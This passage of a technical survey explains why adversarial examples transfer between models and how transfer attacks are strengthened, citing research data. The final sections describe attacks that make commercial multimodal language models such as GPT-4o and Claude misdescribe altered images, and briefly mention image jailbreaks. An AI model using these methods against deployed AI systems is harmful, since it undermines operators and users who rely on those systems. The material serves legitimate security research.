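- c is the surrogate's confidence. On every training picture, half the gap between its highest output and the next highest must exceed c.
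- G is the surrogate's greatest steepness. If no colour value changes by more than s, no output changes by more than G × s.

Suppose the target has answered correctly on every attempt so far. The attacker has trained the surrogate to answer correctly on the latest failed attempt too, with confidence c. Each attempt lies closer to the one before, and after enough rounds the search region extends less than c/G from that failed attempt. No output of the surrogate can change by as much as c within this region, so the highest output stays the highest and the surrogate answers correctly throughout. This contradicts the proof's assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, so the target must have made a mistake on an earlier attempt.

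The region becomes small enough after about

ln(RG/c) / ln(1/q)

rounds. The paper gives no values for G or c, so nobody can work out the limit for its experiments. A rough calculation suggests that it is too high to explain them. If the outputs are probabilities, c can't exceed 0.5. If changing each colour value by one step in 255 can move one of the surrogate's probabilities by 0.5, then G is at least 127.5. Even with the largest possible c, the formula then gives about 345 rounds, while the experiments had at most 200 queries left after the starting set.

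The assumption that the surrogate can always be fooled is a more serious weakness. Some targets have no adversarial example within R of the picture, and the paper discusses defences that can prove this for particular inputs. Such a target answers correctly on every attempt, and the surrogate learns to do the same. By the paper's reasoning, the surrogate eventually answers correctly everywhere in the search region, so the attack on it must fail and the assumption is false.

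The assumption can also fail even when the target has an adversarial example nearby. The later search regions are small and surround the latest failed attempt, so they may not contain that example.

Chistyakova and Pautov call their assumptions mild and say that an attacker can check them in practice. The attacker can check the assumption that the surrogate can be fooled, because the result is visible in each round. Chistyakova and Pautov leave reducing the reliance on this assumption to future work. Without it, the proof shows only that, within a limited number of rounds, either the target makes a mistake or the attacker fails to fool the surrogate. The published procedure has no step for handling that failure.

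## Why do examples made on one model fool another?

A surrogate is useful to an attacker only if its adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They wrote that it was natural to expect the exact changes needed to fool a network to depend on accidents of its training. If so, each network would have its own weak spots, and attacking a surrogate would not help an attacker fool the target.

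### The discovery

To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, whose layers differed in size, on one half. They trained network C, which had the same design as A, on the other half. For each network, they looked for the smallest change that made it misclassify each test digit, then tested the other two networks on the altered digits. They repeated the test with larger versions of the same changes. The table shows how many of the altered digits each network misclassified.

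| Digits altered to fool | Typical change per pixel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

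The smallest changes hardly transferred between networks trained on different halves, given that the networks already misread about 2% of the unaltered digits. Making the changes about two-thirds larger (40% according to the paper) raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%. The smallest change that fools one network moves the picture just past that network's boundary, and another network's boundary may be slightly farther away. Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change must have mattered.

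A second experiment compared six models with different designs. Some of the high error rates it found were not due to transfer. For example, a heavily regularized linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of digits altered to fool a small neural network, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits. Digits altered to fool the linear classifier did transfer to the network, which misclassified 48.1% of them after making no errors on the originals. However, those alterations were more than twice as large as the ones made to fool the network.

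### From one kind of model to another

*Transferability in Machine Learning* extended the test to five techniques: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. The researchers first trained five models with each technique, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. With FGSM at an ε of 0.3, examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. Transfer was weaker within the other three techniques.

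They then trained one model per technique on all 50,000 digits and tested every pairing. The attacks on neural networks, logistic regression and nearest neighbours used an ε of 0.25. Examples made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time, the highest rate the paper highlights between two different techniques, and fooled the decision tree 87.42% of the time.

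| Target | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.82% | 38.27% |
| Decision tree | 47.20% | 89.29% |

A vote among all five models offered only partial protection, with error rates of up to 44.14%. The results depend on the attacks as well as the models. The attack on decision trees altered the pictures less than a tenth as much as the other attacks did, so its examples were less likely to transfer.

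Decision trees have no gradients, so their weakness as targets needs another explanation. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found one by inspecting random forests, which are collections of decision trees. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly is likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere in each tree. The forests were much harder to fool when the attack could change only a few features.

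### How much of an attack carries over

For models with gradients, Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for the strength of a transferred attack. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the input x, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

An attacker with an L2 budget of ε who sees only the surrogate moves the full distance along its gradient:

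δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A white-box attacker uses g itself, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖.

Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has size 3, and the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.2. The transferred attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3, while a white-box attack raises it by 1.5. To match that, the transferred attack needs a perturbation five times as large, assuming the loss stays linear that far. This helps explain why studies of transfer allow larger changes than white-box attacks need.

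A cosine of 0.2 is more than five times the typical value for random noise on a 784-pixel picture, which is about 0.036, even though it corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees.

The toy classifier has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. If a surrogate has learned weights of 1, −1 and 1, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is 0.88. An attacker using the surrogate's weights has to move the input by 0.198 to change the toy classifier's answer, compared with 0.175 using the true weights.

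With an L-infinity budget, only the signs of the surrogate's slopes matter. Changing a feature raises the target's loss if the surrogate's slope has the same sign as the target's, and lowers it if the signs differ. If all the target's slopes are the same size and 60% of the signs match, the attack raises the loss by 60% − 40% = 20% as much as a white-box attack would.

### Which surrogates and targets transfer best

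The formula separates the target's weakness, ‖g‖, from the match between the models, cos θ. Demontis and colleagues tested both on pictures of 8s and 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and did not query the target. For each learning method they built a complex model and a simpler one, mostly by changing the strength of regularization, which penalizes complex solutions.

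Within each type, the simpler targets had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool than the complex ones. Gradient size did not reliably predict vulnerability across types. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. The cosine did allow comparisons across types. When a pair of models had a higher cosine, their adversarial changes were more similar and the transferred attack came closer to the strength of the white-box attack.

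Simpler models also made better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate's training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is trained on a different sample of the same data. An attack on a complex surrogate may climb to a nearby peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular training sample and is absent from the target. A simpler surrogate has fewer of these peaks, although its adversarial examples usually need larger, more visible changes.

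The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attack could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. But the models were small and had two classes, so the advice to choose a simple surrogate may not apply to large networks.

When the loss is linear, the formula also implies that a transferred attack can't beat a white-box one, since a cosine can't exceed 1. On a curved loss, a transferred attack can do better, because a white-box attack can get stuck at a small local maximum that an attack on a smoother surrogate passes over. Demontis and colleagues found cases of this in attacks on training data, and they cite an earlier case with altered inputs.

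### Do the gradients of real models agree?

Papernot and colleagues checked this for the surrogate digit classifiers they had trained on a target's labels. For each pixel, they counted how often the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients were both positive, and compared this with the count expected if the gradients were independent. Their chi-square statistic, which grows as the counts depart from independence, was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the surrogates, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns.

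The agreement is weaker than these large values suggest, because the statistic also grows with the number of pictures. If the test used all 10,000 test digits, every pixel contributed equally, and positive and negative slopes were equally common, the values would mean that the signs agreed in roughly 59% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. By the earlier formula, that much agreement would produce about a fifth of the white-box rise.

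The signs agreed most in the middle of the picture, where the digits are, and agreement increased as the surrogate trained. Within each class, agreement was highest on the pixels relevant to that digit. Surrogates with less agreement also produced examples that transferred less often.

An attacker can use gradient alignment to estimate how well a surrogate will work, but alignment doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have similar gradients.

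### Do models simply learn the same slopes?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear models. This account can also explain transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by Goodfellow, shows the weights of two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST to tell 3s from 7s. The weights look much alike, so the same changes to an image should fool both models.

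Linearity alone can't explain transfer, because two linear models with unrelated weights would have unrelated adversarial examples. It can explain transfer only if the data also leads both models to learn similar weights.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested that second part with an attack that uses no model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s separately, took the difference between the two averages, and moved each digit along it towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4. Some of the resulting images faintly show the other digit, but people can still read them.

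| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so this one direction was enough to make three of the four models useless. The same method also worked on malware detectors, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network.

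Tramèr and colleagues also proved that such a shift must fool a model on at least some inputs if the model's internal features preserve the direction between the class averages well enough. This condition held for every model in the table except the convolutional network, which also resisted the shift best. The simple slopes that models share because of the data therefore explain much of the transfer between simple models, but less of the transfer to the convolutional networks that attackers of image classifiers usually face.

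*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) discusses the linear explanation alongside another common one, that in high-dimensional spaces every input lies close to some decision boundary, and notes that both can be true. The second explains why adversarial examples are easy to find on each model, but not why two models would share them.

### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

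Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many different directions lead to an adversarial example. If there are many, two models have more chances to share one. They looked for directions at right angles to each other, each of which raises the loss by at least some amount γ. Let α be the share of the white-box rise that this requires, so that

α = γ / (ε ‖g‖)

If fooling the model takes a fraction α of the white-box rise, each direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. (The paper prints the ratio α upside down.) The squares of a gradient's cosines with perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can work. If a fifth of the white-box rise is enough, the limit is 25.

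For two fully connected networks and an L2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate, and 2.24 of them also fooled the target. The mixtures fooled the surrogate 80% of the time and the target 63% of the time.

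All these directions lean towards the same gradient by construction, so they do not show dozens of separate weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method whose first attack lay almost exactly along the gradient. When it searched for a second attack at right angles to the first, the best change it found did not fool the model. These directions are therefore better evidence that attacks can work despite poor alignment with the gradient than that models share many different weak spots.

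They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. Starting from a digit, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its answer, and compared the distances. They did this towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class, and a random picture. In most cases the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the digit. For a pair of neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the digit in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's on average.

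An attacker who goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. This fits the earlier finding that enlarging the smallest changes made them transfer far more often. Hardening the target increased the gap between the boundaries to only 0.63, so a change of size 5 still went well past both. The support vector machine was an exception: for attacks made on it, the boundaries were much farther apart.

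### Two accurate models that share no attacks

Two accurate but fragile models don't always fail on the same examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier of 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture and retrained the models. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, but the sign of their product always reveals the class. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model can't, so it has to keep using the shape of the digit.

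Both retrained models were still easy to fool. Changing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic model, and ordinary gradient steps fooled the linear one. Neither change worked on the other model, so an attacker had to make both changes to fool both models.

The counterexample is artificial, since real pictures have no negative pixel values and rarely contain such a perfect clue. It still shows that accuracy and fragility are not enough for transfer. Transfer here depended on whether the two models relied on the same clues.

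### Clues that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a theory of adversarial examples around such clues. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f of the picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to match the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

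It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a faint texture is 0.02 brighter than average in every picture of a cat and 0.02 darker in every picture of a dog. It predicts the class perfectly, so a model trained on these pictures will probably learn to use it. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can make a cat's texture darker than average, and the feature then indicates "dog". Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn to use the same texture, so the same change fools both.

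To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all look mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary trained network to find a small change that makes it classify the picture as a cat.
3. Add the altered picture to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
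4. After treating all the pictures this way, train a new network on the new set from scratch.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary pictures well. It had learned to recognize real cats from pictures that people see as other things, so the small changes must have contained real information about cats. In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random, which made the visible object almost useless as a clue. In another, they applied a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that relied on the visible object would then have labeled real dogs as cats.

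Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of data by rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features a hardened network responded to. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy even under attack. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network did well on unaltered pictures but had almost no resistance to attack. These results held when the new network had a different design, so it wasn't just recovering the original network's weights. It might still be learning patterns specific to the original network as well as facts about the pictures, since that network's responses determined every change.

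I find this the best explanation of why gradients align because it also accounts for the two-pixel counterexample. Attacks did not transfer between those models because only one of them could use the new clue.

### How far the feature theory goes

Ilyas and colleagues concede that shared features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that don't use these features, and a network trained on them doesn't learn the real task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If that is right, bugs should transfer less often than examples based on shared features, and an attack's success rate would depend partly on which kind it tends to find.

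Other critics accept the experiments but question what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they would be fragile because they are small, not because people can't recognize them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features are not real features, because if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone. This matters for what we can learn about the world from the features, but less for an attacker. An example can transfer as long as the surrogate and the target have learned to rely on the same feature, even if other kinds of training would ignore it.

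### Sixty deepfake detectors

If shared clues cause transfer, it should depend on what the two models have in common. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* with 60 programs for spotting faked pictures of faces. They combined six network designs, or backbones, with two kinds of pretraining (on ordinary photographs or on a face-recognition task) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth covered all of them.

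Each detector served as the surrogate for the 59 others, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. The researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures so that a detector would accept them as real, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used two attacks:

- **AutoAttack** is a standard collection of attacks, here a form of PGD and two others.
- **CW-EOT** is a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. It looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, and it aims beyond the boundary by a set margin.

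Both attacks succeeded more than 99.7% of the time against the detector they were made on. Against the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%. The next table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate when the detector pair's other measured properties stayed the same.

| Property the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
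|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| General type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Every shared property helped the examples transfer, but which mattered most depended on the attack. It was the backbone for AutoAttack, and pretraining and training data for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone have similar local slopes, and that detectors trained on the same data learn similar clues. The random shifts and rotations in CW-EOT may remove details that work only on one backbone. However, the two attacks differ in several ways, and the study did not test each difference separately.

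The low averages also show that attacks don't reliably transfer between models just because the models do the same task. All 60 detectors separate real pictures from fake ones, yet attacks made on a single surrogate usually failed. Attacks succeeded much more often with a set of surrogates. Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as vulnerable if either attack on any permitted surrogate produced a version that fooled the target. Even without surrogates that had the target's backbone or all of its fake training pictures, an average of 64.48% of pictures were vulnerable. This is an upper limit, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version works.

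The study did not measure gradients or internal features, so it supports the feature theory only indirectly. It also trained each combination only once, so the effect of chance in training is unknown. Many detectors were poor at spotting manipulations they had not been trained on, so better detectors might give different rates.

### When the attack starts inside the network

Models that give the same answers can still work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. Their simplest case is a network that turns an input x into a list of internal values φ(x), called a representation, and computes its output as

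f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to x therefore changes both outputs equally, so attacks on inputs transfer perfectly.

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first network's output moves by w · δ, but the second's moves by w · Qδ. If the rotation is random, the change is as likely to help the attack on the second network as to hinder it, and its typical effect there shrinks as the representation gets larger. With 512 internal values, the second network's output moves on average about 3.5% as much as the first's, in either direction.

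Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also experimented with ten CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, which they trained from different random starting points. Changes to the pictures worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to make them. Changes to hidden layers transferred much less, though those made at the first layer sometimes worked, perhaps because the networks differed little at that point.

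Language models gave a similar result. The researchers attacked them with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. These rarely worked on independently built models, but they did work across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by further training it on three different datasets. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for those versions and below 0.05 for independent models. A common starting point may also explain part of the effect of pretraining among the deepfake detectors.

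Gupta and colleagues apply the idea to models that accept both pictures and text. Two earlier studies had failed to find pictures that would reliably make several such models answer harmful requests. Altered text did better, though a string of characters made on two models worked every time on some of the 14 others and never on some. The paper explains the failure with pictures by treating altered pictures as changes to a representation, because each model uses its own adapter to translate pictures into a form its language model can read. In support of this, attacks transferred when the researchers changed the adapter's output and used only the language model to compute the changes.

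The adapters are probably the cause, but the simple proof doesn't show it. Every model receives the same pixels, so by the proof, a change to those pixels would transfer perfectly if the models computed the same function. Its failure to transfer means that the models respond differently to the same picture, and that difference would prevent transfer whether or not their representations were aligned.

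## How are transfer attacks made stronger, and do they work on today's models?

Adversarial examples transfer much more easily when the attacker accepts any wrong answer than when the attacker wants a specific one. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on five large ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, altered each photograph to fool one network, and tested the altered version on the other four.

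Untargeted examples fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network used to make them, but on the other networks they did so at most 4% of the time. Larger changes didn't help. The highest rate was still only 10% when the chosen label just had to be among a network's top five.

To see why, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded each network's label across that plane. The networks' boundaries around the correct label lay close together, even though their gradients were almost at right angles. Tramèr and colleagues later found similarly close boundaries in smaller networks trained on digits. Farther from the photograph, the wrong labels differed between networks. At most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels appeared anywhere on a network's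 plane, so an attack that follows a single direction will rarely reach a chosen label.

### One change for several surrogates

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to look for a single change that works on several surrogates at once. If Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives the target class, the attacker minimizes

−log(α₁J₁(x′) + α₂J₂(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′)) + λ d(x, x′)

The weights α add up to 1, and d is the distance from the original picture. The experiments used equal weights and set λ to 0, so only the size and number of the steps limited how much the picture changed.

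A weakness that exists in only one surrogate does little to satisfy this formula, so the search favours weaknesses that the surrogates share. An unseen model is more likely to have those too. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends the method for attackers who can't query the target. It also notes that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

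Liu and colleagues held out each of five networks in turn and made adversarial examples by attacking the other four together. The table shows how often those examples worked on the held-out network.

| Held-out network | Targeted: chosen label | Untargeted: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

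This was a big improvement on 4%, but the ResNets had an advantage because two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. The two networks without a similar surrogate had the lowest targeted rates. The changes were also large, with a root-mean-square of about 30 brightness levels out of 255 in the targeted test. Under the now usual budget of 16/255, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 16 levels.

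The formula also has a weakness, because it averages probabilities. Suppose three surrogates give the target class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.745 and the loss is only 0.29, so the attacker gains little by fooling the fourth. Averaging the four losses would give 1.16, most of it from the fourth surrogate. Even on the surrogates, the examples in the targeted tests produced the chosen label 63% to 99% of the time. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared averaging the probabilities, the losses and the logits, and found that averaging the logits worked best.

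Liu and colleagues also tried their pictures on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. In the earlier tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, researchers had supplied the training data, but Liu's team knew neither Clarifai's training data nor its model, and sent it no queries while preparing the attack. Of 100 targeted pictures made using four surrogates, 76% got labels unrelated to what they showed, and 18% got labels close to the target. For pictures made using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged closeness themselves. For example, when the target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

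### Momentum

An attack can also overfit to the surrogate because of the path it takes. Dong and colleagues note that FGSM takes one large step and often fails even on the surrogate, while repeated FGSM follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it fools the surrogate but tends to end at a local maximum that other models don't have.

Their solution was momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next:

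gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to each new step. With μ at 0, the method is the same as repeated FGSM. Gradients vary in size from step to step, so the attacker divides each one by its L1 norm to keep a single large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps, the step size α is ε/T, which keeps the final change within the budget.

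Suppose one pixel's scaled slopes in three successive steps are 3, −1 and 2. Repeated FGSM brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again, so it ends only one step above its starting value. With μ at 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel gets brighter at every step. The brief reversal, which may come from a small bump in this surrogate's loss, lowers the total but doesn't darken the pixel.

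The next table shows how often untargeted examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network and three others.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Repeated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| With momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Repeating the step made the attack perfect on the surrogate but worse on every other network, a sign of overfitting. Adding momentum roughly doubled the transfer rates without reducing success on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues used this method to win both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still attributes the benefit to the steadier direction of the steps.

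Momentum alone was much less effective against networks hardened by training on adversarial examples made on several models. Dong and colleagues tested three such networks, and attacks made on the best single surrogate, Inception-ResNet v2, fooled them 26.1%, 20.9% and 15.7% of the time.

### Random crops, sizes and shifts

Some changes to a picture fool the surrogate only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so they are unlikely to fool a model that responds to slightly different positions or sizes. To avoid this, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly transforms the picture before computing each gradient, so the change has to work on many versions of it.

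*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) does something similar for small shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the attack blurs a single gradient with a 15-by-15 filter, which approximates the average over the copies. Combined with random transformations and four ordinary surrogates, this fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, even though the attackers had not tailored the examples to any of the defences.

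These methods work well together because each prevents a different kind of overfitting. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that an attack combining momentum, several transformations and four surrogates fooled the same three hardened networks 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of the time.

### Hardened surrogates

The attacker can also choose a surrogate that the attack is less likely to overfit. Demontis and colleagues found that, among small models, attacks tended to transfer better from simpler surrogates with smoother losses. Adversarial training should smooth a large network's loss too, because it penalizes the network when a small change to a training image raises the loss sharply.

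Awad and colleagues tested hardened surrogates. They built ordinary and hardened versions of 36 network designs, then chose small versions of four designs as surrogates and eight larger designs as targets. Each came in both ordinary and hardened form, making 8 surrogates and 16 targets. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255.

The attack, MIG, is itself designed to transfer. It averages the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the real one, weights each pixel by its brightness, and adds momentum. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first row averages the paper's figures for the individual targets.

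| Surrogate used to alter the pictures | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Hardened surrogates produced stronger attacks than unhardened ones on both kinds of target, and the difference was largest when the target was also hardened. Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a defence that protects one model also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking others. Attacks from hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about the same amount, 51 or 52 percentage points. Awad and colleagues stress that accuracy was lowest, at 13.2%, when both models were hardened, but the hardened targets were also less accurate before the attacks.

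Hardened surrogates had a smaller advantage against ordinary targets, and none when the surrogate and target were closely related in some designs. Examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those made on a hardened DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0%. Examples made on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, compared with 22.9% for those made on a hardened B0. An attacker who knows the family of an ordinary target may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family, but a hardened surrogate seems safer when the design is unknown.

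Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the image features the networks use, rather than to smoother gradients. In a picture of an ostrich, the hardened DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If so, an attack on the hardened network would damage features that most models use. Their evidence is a few maps of the image regions each network relied on, and they did not measure how smooth the gradients were, so both explanations remain possible.

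The networks were also only lightly hardened. They had been trained against changes of at most 2 brightness levels, but the attack used 16. More strongly hardened networks might resist the attack better.

### Changing what a language model sees

Many language models now accept pictures and answer in sentences, so an attacker has no fixed list of classes to target. Typically, an image encoder network turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, which the language model works from. Companies rarely publish the encoders in their best products, but anyone can download CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar features.

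The attacker starts with one picture, such as a butterfly, and picks a second that shows what the model should describe instead, such as a person asleep among cats. The attacker then changes the first picture, within a small limit, until CLIP's features for it resemble those of the second. If the commercial model has learned similar features, it will describe a person in bed with cats. The attacker doesn't need to query the commercial model to prepare the attack.

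*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first examines why earlier attacks of this kind failed. In the failed attacks, the changes looked like evenly spread noise with no recognizable detail. The commercial models detected something odd and gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 76% of failures, depending on the attack and the model.

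Their own attack, M-Attack, repeats four steps:

1. Crop a random part of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge the crop to full size.
2. Crop the target picture in the same way, or use all of it.
3. Compute the features of both with three versions of CLIP, and average the three cosine similarities.
4. Change the pixels slightly along the sign of the gradient, and clip the result to the budget.

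Because the crops overlap but differ, the attack has to put recognizable pieces of the target picture into many parts of the source. Without cropping, the altered picture's features matched the target's more closely on the surrogates, but the attack succeeded least often on the commercial models, so an attacker who looked only at the surrogates would have chosen the worst version.

M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's then-current models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Li and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

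### O-Attack and the models of 2026

M-Attack uses only the features from CLIP's last layer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, argue that this ties the attack too closely to the surrogates. They compared two versions of CLIP with two open language models that accept images, and found that some of CLIP's earlier layers resembled the language models' layers more closely than its last layers did. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore matches features at several late layers, up to the last 15 in the largest CLIP model.

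O-Attack also applies dropout, which switches off random parts of each surrogate, so every step uses slightly different networks. The maximum share it can switch off rises during the attack, from 10% to 15% in the largest surrogate and from 5% to 10% in the two smaller ones.

Finally, O-Attack rewards agreement. In each step it scores ten random crops on all three surrogates, which gives 30 similarity scores, and maximizes

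mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same mean as 0.6 and 0.6, but a variance of 0.09 instead of 0. The variance penalty therefore favours the second pair, which depends less on one surrogate. The attack also uses a second set of scores, treated in the same way, to move the picture towards captions of the target picture and away from captions of the source.

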